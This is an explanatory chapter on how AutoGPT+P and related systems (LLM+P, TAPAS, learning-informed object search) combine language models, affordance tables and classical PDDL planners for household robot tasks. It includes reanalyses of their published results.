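The planner itself now judges whether the robot can do something at that moment, which was SayCan's second question. Google DeepMind's (2026) ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark measures, among other things, whether a planning model can predict if a task is possible and whether it asks a person for help when it is unsure. SayCan's list of options did not include asking for help.

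## AutoGPT+P: from a camera image to a plan

SayCan recalculated its affordances at every step, as the chance that a skill would succeed from where the robot stood. A robot can also look affordances up in a table prepared in advance. *AutoGPT+P* (Birr, Pohl, Younes and Asfour, 2024) describes a planner of this kind, built at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany and tested on two humanoid robots. The name comes from AutoGPT, an open-source program that inspired how the system chooses its next step. The planner used the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced.

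Plan, one of the system's four internal tools, does the actual planning. It assumes that the robot already has information about every object it needs.

### A scene as a list

The robot's camera takes a picture, and an object detector finds each object in it, names its class and draws a box around it. The program then looks up the class in the object affordance mapping, the table that links each class of object to the actions it allows. For every affordance of every object, it adds one entry to a list. Birr and colleagues write the scene S as

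S = {p₁, …, pₙ}, where pᵢ = (oᵢ, kᵢ, aᵢ, bᵢ)

Here o is the object's class, k is a number that distinguishes objects of the same class, a is a single affordance, and b is the box, given as four numbers between 0 and 1 that fix its place in the image. For example, the camera might see a knife and two cups. If the table links knives to grasping, cutting and stirring, and cups to grasping, holding liquid and drinking, the scene has nine entries, three for each object.

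Two functions produce the list. Object detection turns an image I into a set of objects with their numbers and boxes. The object affordance mapping, or OAM, turns a class into a set of affordances. Together they make up object affordance detection, or OAD:

OAD(I) = {(o, k, a, b) | a ∈ OAM(o), (o, k, b) ∈ ObjectDetection(I)}

The scene pairs each detected object with every affordance that the table lists for its class. The mapping depends only on o, so it uses nothing from the image except the object's name. If the detector gets the name wrong, the mapping gives the object all the affordances of the wrong class.

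This method doesn't require training a vision system to recognise affordances. ChatGPT can supply a row for a new class of object, but the detector must also be able to recognise that class. In a comparison with earlier systems, Birr and colleagues list novel classes among the things their system cannot handle.

### Asking ChatGPT what things are for

Birr and colleagues drew up a list of 40 affordances, each with a short description, and used 16 of them for planning. The affordances range from "grasp" to "heat-resistance", which means an object is safe above 100 degrees Celsius. The researchers tried three ways of using ChatGPT to identify which objects have which affordances.

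The method that needed the fewest queries was to name an object, give the language model the whole list of affordances and ask which ones applied. The answers were often wrong, possibly because some descriptions were unclear. AutoGPT+P then used a separate yes-or-no question for each affordance, which allowed each one to be worded precisely. For 70 object classes and 40 affordances, this means 2,800 questions.

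The last method dealt with affordances that combine several conditions. "Sturdy-support", for example, means that an object can hold other things and that someone can cut on top of it. In early trials, ChatGPT did badly when asked about several conditions at once, so Birr and colleagues asked about each condition separately and combined the answers logically.

They used 30 classes of object to improve the wording and 70 others for the test. Precision is the share of the model's entries that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct entries that the model found. F1 combines the two:

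F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Way of asking | GPT-3.5: precision | Recall | F1 | GPT-4: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list at once | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Yes-or-no questions, split and combined | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The wording of the questions mattered more than the model. GPT-3.5 with split questions did much better than GPT-4 with the whole list.

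About 13% of the entries in even the best table were wrong, and it lacked 9% of those it should have had. F1 counts the two kinds of error alike, but they affect a robot differently. If the table wrongly links forks to cutting, the planner may produce a plan that fails when the robot tries it. If the table omits a correct entry, the planner ignores an object that would have worked. Plain yes-or-no questions to GPT-4 missed fewer affordances but produced more false ones, so they might suit a robot that can safely try things and fail. Either kind of error affects every object of the class until someone corrects the table. Birr and colleagues suggest replacing yes or no with a probability, which the robot could lower when a user tells it that forks are no good for cutting.

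### Where the robot's own abilities come in

Birr and colleagues say this is not Gibson's notion of an affordance, because they leave out the agent's capabilities and do not identify affordances from visual features. They side with the representationalists, who treat affordances as knowledge inside the agent, a view Chemero and Turvey had criticised. They also assign affordances to whole objects, so the table lists grasping and cutting for a knife without linking grasping to the handle or cutting to the blade.

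An earlier proposal shows what it would mean to keep the robot in the definition. Hertzberg, Lingemann and colleagues (2008), in *Does It Help a Robot Navigate to Call Navigability an Affordance?*, compare a low robot that can drive under tables with one as tall as a table, which has to keep to the aisles. The same floor is navigable in different places for each. They suggest that robots could still share general rules, such as this one:

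Navigable(agent, region) ∧ In(location, region) → CanMoveTo(agent, location)

An agent can move to any location in a region that is navigable for it. This rule holds for any robot, but each robot determines what is navigable in its own way, using its own sensors and dimensions. The Karlsruhe table has no column for the agent, so it could record only that floors are navigable, not for which agents.

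AutoGPT+P considers the agent at a later step, using a list of capabilities for each robot or person in the scene. The program derives a robot's list from the skills installed on it. To cut a cucumber, the planner needs both an object that affords cutting and an agent that can cut. The lists account for large differences between agents, such as a robot that can pour but has no skill for opening cartons, but not for whether an object fits a particular gripper. If a mug is too wide for the gripper, the planner will still propose a grasp that fails, because the table lists mugs as graspable and the robot has the capability to grasp.

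### One action for every object that will do

A PDDL description consists of a domain and a problem. The domain contains the general rules, which define the types of thing that exist, what can be true of them, and the actions, with their preconditions and effects. The problem describes a particular case by giving the objects present, the starting state and the goal.

AutoGPT+P writes a new domain for each scene and makes every affordance a type of object. The classes that belong to an affordance a are those for which the table lists it:

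sub(a) = {o | a ∈ OAM(o), o ∈ O}

Here O is the set of classes present in the scene. "Cut" becomes a type, and the knife belongs to it. An engineer can then define one cutting action that accepts any object of type "cut" as its tool. The planner cannot select a sponge for cutting, because a sponge is not of that type. This works like one of Norman's physical constraints.

The program treats agents in the same way. Each capability c becomes a type, and the agents that belong to it are those that have the capability:

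sub(c) = {π | c ∈ C_π}

Here π is an agent and C_π is its set of capabilities. Each action also has a cost that depends on who performs it. If a robot's actions cost 1 and a person's cost 1,000, the plan will include the person only when the robot can't do the task alone. In one trial the user wanted a drink, and the only one available was milk in a closed carton. In the plan, the person opened the carton, and the robot picked it up and poured. At those costs, the plan would total 1,002.

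The affordance table spares an engineer from sorting every class of object into types such as "surface" by hand. Birr and colleagues overstate this benefit when they argue that without affordances they would need a separate "place" action for every combination of objects. An engineer could instead define the "surface" type and list the tables and counters that belong to it.

Planning with affordances is older than large language models. In *Grounding planning operators by affordances*, Lörken and Hertzberg (2008) proposed a planner that does not distinguish between objects with the same function. Their robot resembled a small crane and worked with toy blocks and switches. Birr and colleagues credit them with being the first to use affordances in PDDL.

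Hertzberg and Lörken's slides, *Plan-based Control in an Affordance-based Robot Control Architecture*, work through a simulated example in which a robot has to get into the next room. The planner finds five steps: lift something, carry it to the switch, trigger the switch, go to the door and change rooms. The "lift" action requires that the robot be in a certain region, that the region be marked "liftable", and that the robot not be holding anything. The blocks have no individual names, so the robot can lift any block in the region and try a different one if a lift fails. Hertzberg and Lörken make fun of planners that can only fetch "Glass_42 with water" when someone wants a glass of water.

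The drawback, as Birr and colleagues point out, is that users can't ask this robot for a particular block. AutoGPT+P keeps the names of objects alongside their affordances, so a user can ask for the apple and leave the planner to choose the knife. The older system was closer to Gibson's view in that its robot marked a region as liftable when its sensors picked up the cues for lifting, without first identifying the type of object.

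### Dividing the work with a classical planner

AutoGPT+P took its division of labour from *LLM+P*, a system by Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023). They considered language models bad planners but good translators, and treated PDDL as another language to translate into. A human expert wrote the domain, GPT-4 translated an English description of the task into a problem file, and a classical planner searched for the steps.

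LLM+P found a correct plan for 97 of 140 test problems, 20 in each of seven kinds of task, such as stacking blocks, mixing cocktails and changing tyres. When GPT-4 wrote the plans itself, with a worked example to follow, it solved 24. Its plans often ignored preconditions, for instance by reusing a shot glass without cleaning it.

The classical planner also produced more efficient plans. In a test on a home robot, the user wanted a mustard bottle taken to the pantry and an empty soup can thrown away. GPT-4 planned to deliver the bottle and then come back for the can, with a plan cost of 31. The classical planner had the robot put the bottle down on the way, throw the can away and pick the bottle up again, with a plan cost of 22.

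Most of LLM+P's failures came from mistakes in the problem file. In a task about painting floor tiles, GPT-4 left out some connections between tiles, which made the problem unsolvable, and LLM+P solved none of the 20. LLM+P also failed on all 140 problems when it wasn't given a worked example of a problem file. In one file written without an example, GPT-4 made up the term "empty" for the robot's arm and forgot to say that a block was on the table.

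According to the first version of Birr and colleagues' paper, from February 2024, the model in AutoGPT+P writes only the goal, and the program derives the starting state from the scene.

| Part of the problem | LLM+P | AutoGPT+P |
|---|---|---|
| Types and actions | A human expert | A program, from the affordance table and the agents' capabilities |
| Objects and starting state | The language model, from a description in English | A program, from the camera and the robot's memory |
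| Goal | The language model | The language model, with automatic checks |
| Steps | A classical planner | A classical planner |

The language model no longer has to write down where the apple is, so it can't omit that information, but it can still write the wrong goal.

### The apple and the trash can

When Birr and colleagues gave their system the request "Pick up the apple and move it to the trash", ChatGPT wrote this goal:

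`and (inhand apple0 robot0) (in apple0 trash_can0)`

No plan can satisfy this goal, because it requires the apple to be in the robot's hand and in the trash can at the same time. The request lists two actions in order, but a PDDL goal describes only the final state, and the model turned each action into a condition on that state.

The program checks every goal before passing it to the planner. It first checks the syntax for misplaced brackets, invented terms, objects that are not in the scene, and terms with the wrong type or number of objects. The apple goal has no such errors. The program then uses Prolog, a logic programming language, to check the goal against hand-written rules about what cannot be true together. If a goal contains "or", the program splits it into its alternatives and accepts it if at least one alternative breaks no rule.

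The apple goal breaks the rule that an object in someone's hand cannot be anywhere else. The program therefore sends the model an error message, written in advance, which explains the contradiction and asks for a correction. ChatGPT replied with:

`in apple0 trash_can0`

The robot will still pick up the apple, because the planner has no other way to get it into the trash can. If a corrected goal also fails the checks, the program sends another message, up to a fixed number of attempts.

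These checks do not test whether a goal is what the user wanted. In the trials on real robots, the request "Bring me a glass" produced a goal of holding a cup, the nearest thing available, and standing next to the person without handing it over. When a user said "I spilled my milk on the table", the model wrote a goal of cleaning table 1, although the person was at table 0. Both goals passed the checks because they were consistent.

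### Results on SayCan's instructions

Birr and colleagues tested the Plan tool in simulation, where no gripper could slip. The program received a complete and correct list of the objects and their locations, so errors in interpreting a camera image could not affect the plans. A plan succeeded if its simulated effects met a goal state that the testers had written beforehand. The results therefore measure whether the plans were valid, not how often a robot would finish the job.

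One test used SayCan's 101 instructions and three more about drawers. The table gives the number of tasks GPT-4 solved in each family, calculated from the published rates.

| Family | Tasks | GPT-4 writes the plan | GPT-4 writes the plan, with affordances listed | Plan tool without correction | Plan tool with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 15 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Abstract verbs | 15 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
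| Abstract nouns | 15 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 15 |
| Structured language | 15 | 13 | 9 | 3 | 14 |
| Embodiment | 11 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Crowd-sourced | 15 | 14 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| Long-horizon | 15 | 6 | 5 | 12 | 15 |
| Drawer | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 104 | 67 | 61 | 81 | 102 |
| Published average | | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

(The average of 0.66 fits these counts only without the drawer tasks.)

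Correcting the goals raised the success rate from 0.78 to 0.98, a gain of 21 tasks. Eleven of those were in the structured family, whose requests spell out what to do, much as the apple request does. GPT-4 solved 13 of the 15 structured tasks when it wrote the plan itself, probably because a list of actions is already most of a plan. Turning the same list into a description of the final state is harder, and only 3 of the 15 tasks succeeded with this approach without correction.

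For comparison, Birr and colleagues give SayCan's planning rate as 0.81, its result in the real office kitchen. They warn that the two systems can't be compared directly because SayCan used PaLM, which they could not access. The choice of model made a large difference in their own tests, where the Plan tool's success rate with GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4 was 0.40, about half of SayCan's.

The two systems also had different information. SayCan scored only 0.64 on the embodiment family, and Ahn and colleagues attributed most of those failures to wrong affordance scores. The simulated robot in Karlsruhe always had correct information about where it was and what it was holding. Birr and colleagues attribute their perfect score in this family to having the model write only the goal, but the simulation probably helped too. The scoring also differed, since human judges had assessed SayCan's plans.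 SayCan's scores for nouns and verbs are reversed between its own paper and the Karlsruhe table, so one pair of labels is presumably wrong.

### From "bring me the apple" to "I am thirsty"

Birr and colleagues also wrote six sets of 30 tasks to find out where the model stopped understanding what users wanted. The tasks included cutting, heating, cleaning and pouring. Most scenes had about 30 objects.

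| Set | What is different about it | GPT-4 without correction | GPT-4 with correction | GPT-3.5 with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Task | The request names an action | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Simple Goal | The request describes the result | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Complex Scene | As Simple Goal, with 100 objects | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Complex Goal | Parts joined by words such as "and", "or" and "if" | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
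| Knowledge | The goal depends on common knowledge | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Implicit | The request only hints at a goal | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| All | | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

With GPT-4, the system was nearly perfect when users said plainly what they wanted, even among 100 objects. But it solved 17 of the 30 Knowledge tasks and 14 of the 30 Implicit ones, which include remarks such as "I am thirsty". Correction added only four solved tasks across all six sets with GPT-4, because a misunderstood request usually still produces a consistent goal. With GPT-3.5, correction added 30, 18 of them in the crowded scenes.

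Some of these failures might seem less like mistakes to a person. Someone who says "I am thirsty" could be happy with water, milk or juice, but a plan counts as a success only if it matches something in the answer key. Birr and colleagues think the system should ask when a request is unclear, but it has no way to do so. They repeat the point in a later summary of the project, where they also call for feedback during execution so that the robot can retry a failed action.

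With GPT-4 and correction, 138 of the 146 successful plans were as short as possible. The other eight were longer mainly because the model had written too narrow a goal. For example, when asked for an apple or a banana, the model might write a goal that mentions only the apple, and the robot would fetch it even if the banana was closer.

The planner's search slowed down in crowded scenes. With GPT-4, the average time rose from 28 seconds for 30 objects to 59 seconds for 100. The language model accounted for less than 3 seconds of the increase.

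### Affordances in the prompt and in the planner

Birr and colleagues had GPT-4 write plans from a description of the scene and the available actions. When they added each object's affordances to the prompt, the success rate fell from 0.66 to 0.59. With GPT-3.5 it fell from 0.14 to 0.12. They had expected an improvement. They think the extra information, which took up almost half of the prompt, was too much for the model to process, so the model strayed from the task.

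The drop from 67 successful tasks to 61 may be chance. Both versions attempted the same tasks, and the totals for each family imply that at least nine changed from success to failure and at least three from failure to success. If the list of affordances made no difference and each change was equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as nine to three would occur about 15% of the time. If other tasks changed in both directions and cancelled out within a family, a six-task gap would be even more likely to arise by chance. Still, the result counts against the idea that listing affordances helps GPT-4 a great deal.

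Birr and colleagues did not test their explanation, for example by listing only the affordances that mattered for the task or by adding the same amount of irrelevant text. Another possible explanation is that the list mostly repeated information GPT-4 already had, since ChatGPT had produced the table. GPT-4's plans in the LLM+P tests failed because the model lost track of preconditions, such as whether a glass was clean, and a list of affordances such as glasses holding liquid doesn't help with that.

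GPT-4 did much better with the Plan tool, which put the affordances into the planner's rules. It solved 81 tasks without correction and 102 with it. Birr and colleagues conclude that affordances are more useful in a rule-based system than in a prompt. The results are consistent with that conclusion but can't establish it, because the two versions also differ in other ways. In the Plan tool, the model writes a goal but no steps, and a classical planner keeps track of every precondition. LLM+P improved by a similar amount, from 24 problems solved to 97, with a classical planner and no affordance table. Measuring what the affordances added would require running the Plan tool with ordinary hand-written types in their place, and Birr and colleagues report no such test.

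### Do newer models need the planner?

GPT-4 needed help with planning, but newer models need much less. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested several models without tools on 360 new PDDL problems, some with hundreds of blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none of them and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best of three classical planners solved 234. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when every name was replaced with a random string, which removed the meaning of words like "drive" and "load".

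Classical planners still have some advantages. They run on a single processor core, often finish within seconds, and in some versions guarantee the shortest plan. Whether a language model gains from working through PDDL now depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports tests on four sets of planning problems from the PlanBench benchmark. With the PDDL method, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the sets and more than 90% of the fourth, far more than it solved alone. The smaller GPT-5 mini improved from 77% to 92%, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the method.

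Writing the goal is a separate problem. Paulius, Agostini and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping Object-Level Planning with Large Language Models*, argue that a language model without a body will often write PDDL goals that are hard for a robot to satisfy. They have ChatGPT write something closer to a recipe, describing how each object should change at each step, and a program turns every step into a small goal for the planner. In simulated tasks with blocks, this worked much better than the alternatives they tried. The models that Corrêa and colleagues tested received their goals already written in PDDL, so their scores don't measure how well those models would turn a request like "I am thirsty" into a goal.

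## AutoGPT+P: choosing the next step and replacing missing objects

The Plan tool can use only the objects already on the robot's list. If a user wants milk in a glass and the list contains no glass, there may be one in the next room or none at all. AutoGPT+P handles such cases by running the Plan tool inside a loop. The language model, not the classical planner, picks one of the four internal tools, reads what changed and picks again.

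### Four internal tools and one memory

At each turn, a program puts the robot's memory into ordinary language and gives it to the model along with the request. Birr and colleagues write the memory as

M = (S, R, L, l, λ, Alt, p)

S is the scene, which is a list of objects and their affordances. R contains relations between objects, such as a cup being on a table. L is the set of known locations, and l is where the robot and any people are. λ is the history of instructions, Alt is the set of substitutes found so far, and p is the latest plan.

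| Internal tool | What it does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The model writes a goal, the planner finds the steps and the robot carries them out | Stores the plan and ends the loop |
| Partial Plan | The same, but the prompt allows an incomplete goal | Stores the plan, and the loop goes on |
| Explore | The robot moves to an unexplored location and takes a picture | Adds the objects found there, with their affordances, to S |
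| Suggest Alternative | The program looks for a substitute for a missing object | Adds a pair such as "glass → cup" to Alt |

If the model picks no tool at all, the program counts the task as failed.

### A glass of milk without a glass

Suppose the robot is at a table with a coffee cup and a closed carton of milk, and the user asks for a glass of milk. The model finds no glass in the memory, so it picks Suggest Alternative for the missing glass, and the tool suggests the coffee cup. The model then picks Plan and sets milk in the cup as the goal. The planner assigns opening the carton to the person because the robot can't do it. In a 2025 summary of the project, Birr and colleagues show the humanoid robot ARMAR-DE responding to this request by asking "Can I use a cup instead of a glass?" and then asking the person to open the milk. If the robot had started in another room, the model would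 have needed to pick Explore first.

The Plan tool makes some substitutions itself. For example, if the user has not named a knife, it may cut with any object of type "cut". Birr and colleagues call this implicit substitution. Suggest Alternative makes explicit substitutions, which replace objects the user did name. In the 2010s, Iman Awaad and colleagues built a planner that made explicit substitutions using affordances drawn from dictionary definitions.

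In the robot trial described earlier, the user asked for a glass of water, but the only drink was milk in a closed carton. The model called Suggest Alternative twice, replacing the glass with a coffee cup and the water with milk, and then planned to pour the milk into the cup. Four wordings of the request led to this plan, including "I am thirsty" and "I want to drink water", and Birr and colleagues counted all four as successes. Milk is a reasonable response to "I am thirsty", but someone who asked for water might well refuse it. The published list of steps doesn't include asking the user about either replacement.

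### How the program finds a substitute

Suggest Alternative first looks up the missing object's affordances in the table. The language model then picks the ones relevant to the task. For a glass of milk, these might be holding liquid and drinking, but not pouring. The program rules out every object in the scene that lacks any of the relevant affordances.

Next, the program finds which of the relevant affordances is rarest in the scene, assuming that the rarest is the most informative. In a kitchen, for example, nearly everything affords grasping but few things afford drinking. The language model then chooses, from the objects that passed the filter, the one most similar to the missing object with regard to that affordance. If no object passed, or if the model's answer isn't one of those that did, the program prompts the model directly for the best replacement in the scene.

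The paper's printed procedure, Algorithm 2, has a different filter from the one in the text. Let A be the affordances of the missing object and A′ the ones relevant to the task. The two rules are:

Text: keep object o if A′ ⊆ OAM(o)

Algorithm 2: keep object o if OAM(o) ⊆ A

The first rule is that a substitute must do everything the task requires. The second is that it must do nothing the missing object can't do. The difference between these rules is large. Suppose, as an invented example, that a glass affords grasping, holding liquid, pouring and drinking, and that the task needs holding liquid and drinking.

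| Object | Affordances | Rule in the text | Rule in Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee cup | Grasp, hold liquid, pour, drink, withstand heat | Keep | Remove |
| Jug | Grasp, hold liquid, pour | Remove | Keep |
| Toy block | Grasp | Remove | Keep |
| Sponge | Grasp, wipe | Remove | Remove |

The printed rule rejects the cup because it can also withstand heat, and keeps the toy block. The mistake is probably only in the paper, because the real program did better than the direct question. A program with the printed filter would have had trouble doing that, since it would often have given the model poor candidates or none.

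Even the rule in the text depends heavily on the affordance table. The best table lacked 9% of the entries it should have, and one missing entry is enough to exclude a good substitute. If such gaps are independent, a suitable object passes the filter 91% of the time when one affordance is relevant, 83% when two are, and 75% when three are. The test of Suggest Alternative used the 70 object classes that Birr and colleagues had labelled by hand, so its results may not include errors of this kind.

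### Thirty scenarios with something missing

For that test, Birr and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, each with a task, a missing object and a list of acceptable substitutes. In scenes of three sizes, they compared the affordance method with asking the model a single direct question. The published rates, such as 0.73, are consistent with 30 trials at each size.

| Objects in the scene | GPT-3.5, direct question | GPT-3.5, with affordances | GPT-4, direct question | GPT-4, with affordances |
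|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 70 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

With GPT-4, affordances made no difference among five objects and added four successes out of 30 in each of the larger scenes. That is a small number to go on. The standard error of a success rate p over n trials is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a rate of 0.80 over 30 trials, the standard error is 0.073, which gives a 95% margin of about 14 points either way, as wide as the gap between the two methods. Both methods were tested on the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. But even if using affordances never turned a right answer into a wrong one, four changes in the same direction would occur by chance one time in eight.

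With 70 objects in the scene, GPT-3.5's successes rose from 10 to 24. Chance would produce a gain that large at most about 1% of the time, however the results on individual tasks changed. So the method clearly helped the weaker model in a crowded scene, and it may have helped the stronger one.

It is less clear that the affordances themselves caused these results, because the method also splits one hard question into several easy ones and shortens the list of candidates. Birr and colleagues suggest that this guidance may be why GPT-3.5 performed almost as well as GPT-4. A fairer comparison would lead the model through similar steps without the table.

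### The whole system on 150 scenarios

Birr and colleagues tested the full loop in simulation on five sets of 30 scenarios. The first set came from the earlier tests of the Plan tool. The Combined set repeats the Suggest Alternative scenarios, except that the robot knows only the place where it starts and has to explore the rest. The table's last column gives the share of scenarios the model completed with the fewest possible calls to internal tools.

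| Set | GPT-3.5: success | GPT-4: success | GPT-4: shortest plan | GPT-4: fewest tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Partial Plan | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Explore | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Suggest Alternative | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Combined | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| All | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

GPT-4 succeeded in 118 of the 150 scenarios and GPT-3.5 in 38. GPT-4's overall rate has a standard error of 0.033, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.72 to 0.85. The interval for a single set is more than twice as wide. Birr and colleagues attribute the drop from 0.77 to 0.70 in the Combined set to exploration, but the difference is only two scenarios. These intervals also rest on the assumption that the scenarios are a random sample of what people ask robots to do, but the researchers wrote them. The researchers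 themselves advise caution because the scenarios are limited in scope.

GPT-3.5 did about as well on the Plan and Partial Plan sets as it had with the Plan tool alone. When a task required Explore or Suggest Alternative, it seemed to pick internal tools at random.

GPT-4's most common mistake in the Explore and Combined sets was to pick Plan too early, before the robot had looked everywhere relevant or found a replacement. In the Suggest Alternative set, most failures came from unsuitable substitutes. When exploring, GPT-4 always sent the robot to the right place if the request included a hint, as in "Bring me the cucumber from the fridge". Without a hint, it seemed to choose locations at random, and once sent the robot to look for vegetables at the window. GPT-4 surely had enough general knowledge to try the fridge first, but did not apply it.

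The Partial Plan set has the widest gap between how often GPT-4 succeeded and how often it used the fewest possible calls: 25 of the 30 scenarios against only four. It often called Suggest Alternative unnecessarily or got stuck choosing Partial Plan repeatedly. The loop's design may be part of the cause. As Birr and colleagues describe it, only Plan ends the loop successfully, so the model has no internal tool for reporting that the robot has done all it can of a task it can't finish.

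### Why object affordances don't settle the choice

Suppose again that the user wants a glass and the memory contains none. If a cupboard is still unexplored, the right choice may be Explore. If the robot has looked everywhere and there is a cup, the right choice is Suggest Alternative. If nothing will do as a substitute, it is Partial Plan. The choice depends on what the robot has not yet seen, but the affordance table lists only what objects are for, so its entry for "glass" is the same in all three cases.

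The internal tools also have preconditions. Explore is useful only while some location remains unexplored, and Suggest Alternative only when the object is missing. A program could check both against the memory, as AutoGPT+P already checks goals for contradictions, but Birr and colleagues describe no such check. In one of the robot trials, the user asked for "a cup of water" and the model kept calling Suggest Alternative for the coffee cup, which was on the table in front of the robot. A simple check would have blocked those calls. It is harder to write a rule for whether to search another room before offering a cup instead of a glass, because that depends on how far away the room is, how likely it is to contain a glass and how much the user minds the substitution.

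Birr and colleagues conclude that the remaining difficulties come mainly from the model selecting the wrong internal tools, and that the selection process needs rethinking. In their 2025 summary, they also emphasize requests that only hint at what the user wants.

### Twenty requests to real robots

The trials on ARMAR-6 and ARMAR-DE covered four tasks: moving a sponge, handing over a glass, pouring a drink and wiping a table. Birr and colleagues worded each task in five ways, and the system planned successfully for 15 of the 20 requests. They made the robots' work easier by providing ready-made models of the objects and a complete map, using no real liquid for the pouring, and having the program ignore classes of object that the detector often reported by mistake.

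The main text attributes most of the failures to objects that were not really there or to bad grasps. The paper's appendix lists the five failed requests, and they point elsewhere:

| Request | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| "Put the sponge next to the spraybottle" | The detector misidentified the spray bottle |
| "Put the sponge on the table in front of you" | The robot had moved to explore, and the Plan tool did not know where it had started |
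| "Bring me a glass" | The goal left the cup in the robot's own hand |
| "I want a cup of water" | The model kept calling Suggest Alternative |
| "I spilled my milk on the table" | The goal named the wrong table |

Only the first is a detection error. The other four involve a wrong goal or a wrong internal tool. The list excludes bad grasps because the researchers restarted the experiment when a robot failed to carry out a plan. The score of 15 out of 20 is therefore a rate of correct planning, and the paper gives no rate for finished tasks.

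AutoGPT+P gets no report of whether a skill worked, so it can't retry a failed grasp or plan again from the new situation, which Inner Monologue had already allowed in 2022. This is a problem outside the laboratory, where nobody would restart the experiment after a failure. Birr and colleagues also note that the system treats everything as certain, including what the camera has detected and what the user meant. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026), discussed further in a later section, addresses unclear commands on two other robots.

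### Later systems: when to search

One way to stop a model from planning too early is to take the decision away from it. Arnob, Merlin and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Task Planning with Missing Objects using Learning-Informed Object Search*, make searching an ordinary action in the classical plan. Their "find" action takes the robot from its present location through a series of possible hiding places until it has the object, and then on to wherever the object has to go. The planner treats "find" as certain to succeed, but charges for it according to how long the search is likely to take. For a search that tries place a next, the expected cost is

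Q = travel to a + search of a + P × (pick up + travel to target) + (1 − P) × Q′

Here P is the probability that the object is at a, and Q′ is the expected cost of continuing the search from there. In an example with invented distances, the vegetables are in the fridge with probability 0.95 and at the window with probability 0.05. The fridge is 6 metres from the robot, the window is 2 metres away, and the two are 7 metres apart. The robot travels an average of 6 + 0.05 × 7 = 6.35 metres before finding the vegetables if it tries the fridge first, and 2 + 0.95 × 7 = 8.65 metres if it tries the window first. It should therefore try the fridge first, even though the window is nearer.

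Arnob and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate P from the names of rooms, containers and objects, using 500 simulated homes. They then ran 100 trials of each of five tasks. When the robot had to deliver three objects, always searching the nearest place gave an average score of 134 on a measure based mainly on distance, where lower is better. Searching by the learned probabilities reduced the score to 109, and letting the planner use expected scores to decide what to look for first reduced it to 95. On the longest task, making both breakfast and coffee, the full method succeeded in 83% of trials and one of the simpler methods in 90%, because the full method's planner ran out of time more often.

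They also tried the method on Spot, a four-legged robot, in four arrangements of a two-room home. In one, their method took 174 seconds and the nearest-first method took 311. In another, with a water bottle on a desk and a phone on a couch, their method did slightly worse than the alternatives because it searched the likelier places first.

This removes the choice between Plan and Explore, but not the need for Suggest Alternative. The robot must be told in advance which objects exist, so it never has to conclude that the home has no glass. It can choose among alternatives only if the goal already lists them, as the breakfast task does. *Large-language-model-guided State Estimation For Partially Observable Task And Motion Planning* (2026) similarly proposes using common sense about where things are, and adds that similar objects tend to be kept together, so a robot that comes across forks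 could expect spoons nearby.

### Later systems: noticing what is missing, and recovering

Tamim Asfour, who leads the Karlsruhe work, also co-authored *Adaptive Domain Modeling with Language Models* (Babu, Schillinger and Asfour, 2025), which describes its planner, TAPAS, as building on approaches such as AutoGPT+P. TAPAS uses one language-model agent to write the planning domain, a second for the starting state and a third for the goal. Later agents can call software tools to request changes from earlier ones. For example, if the goal needs an object that the starting state lacks, the goal agent calls "missing_objects" and describes the object. The model can therefore report a gap when it reaches one while writing the goal, without having to foresee it. The receiving agent can also refuse a request, as the domain agent did when another agent wrongly reported that the domain lacked something.

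TAPAS, which ran on newer models, solved 88% of problems across the seven kinds from LLM+P with GPT-4o and, according to the published table, an average of 99% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The smaller GPT-4o mini solved no problems of four of the seven kinds. In a separate test, the goals mentioned the robot's battery, and the agents were supposed to ask the user for its starting level. They succeeded 70% of the time on the floor-painting task, and failed mainly because an agent sometimes assumed a level instead of asking. Babu and colleagues did not run TAPAS on the 150 Karlsruhe scenarios, so its effect on the earlier mistakes is unknown.

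TAPAS also has a validator, an agent that reads the record of the robot's actions and the final state of the scene. If the goal isn't met, it tells the agent in charge of execution what to try next. It can't send the problem back to the classical planner, a step Babu and colleagues leave to future work. *Grounding Language Models with Semantic Digital Twins for Robotic Planning* (2025) describes a similar "failure resolver". In one example, a simulated robot can't see a bottle in a fridge, and the resolver has it crouch and try again. In another, a knife doesn't fit in a small drawer, so the robot opens a different one.

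*Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (2026) combines a language model with a probabilistic planner to try to prevent failures. The model predicts where a task might go wrong, either because an object is missing or because the person doing the task lacks some ability, so the robot can act in advance.

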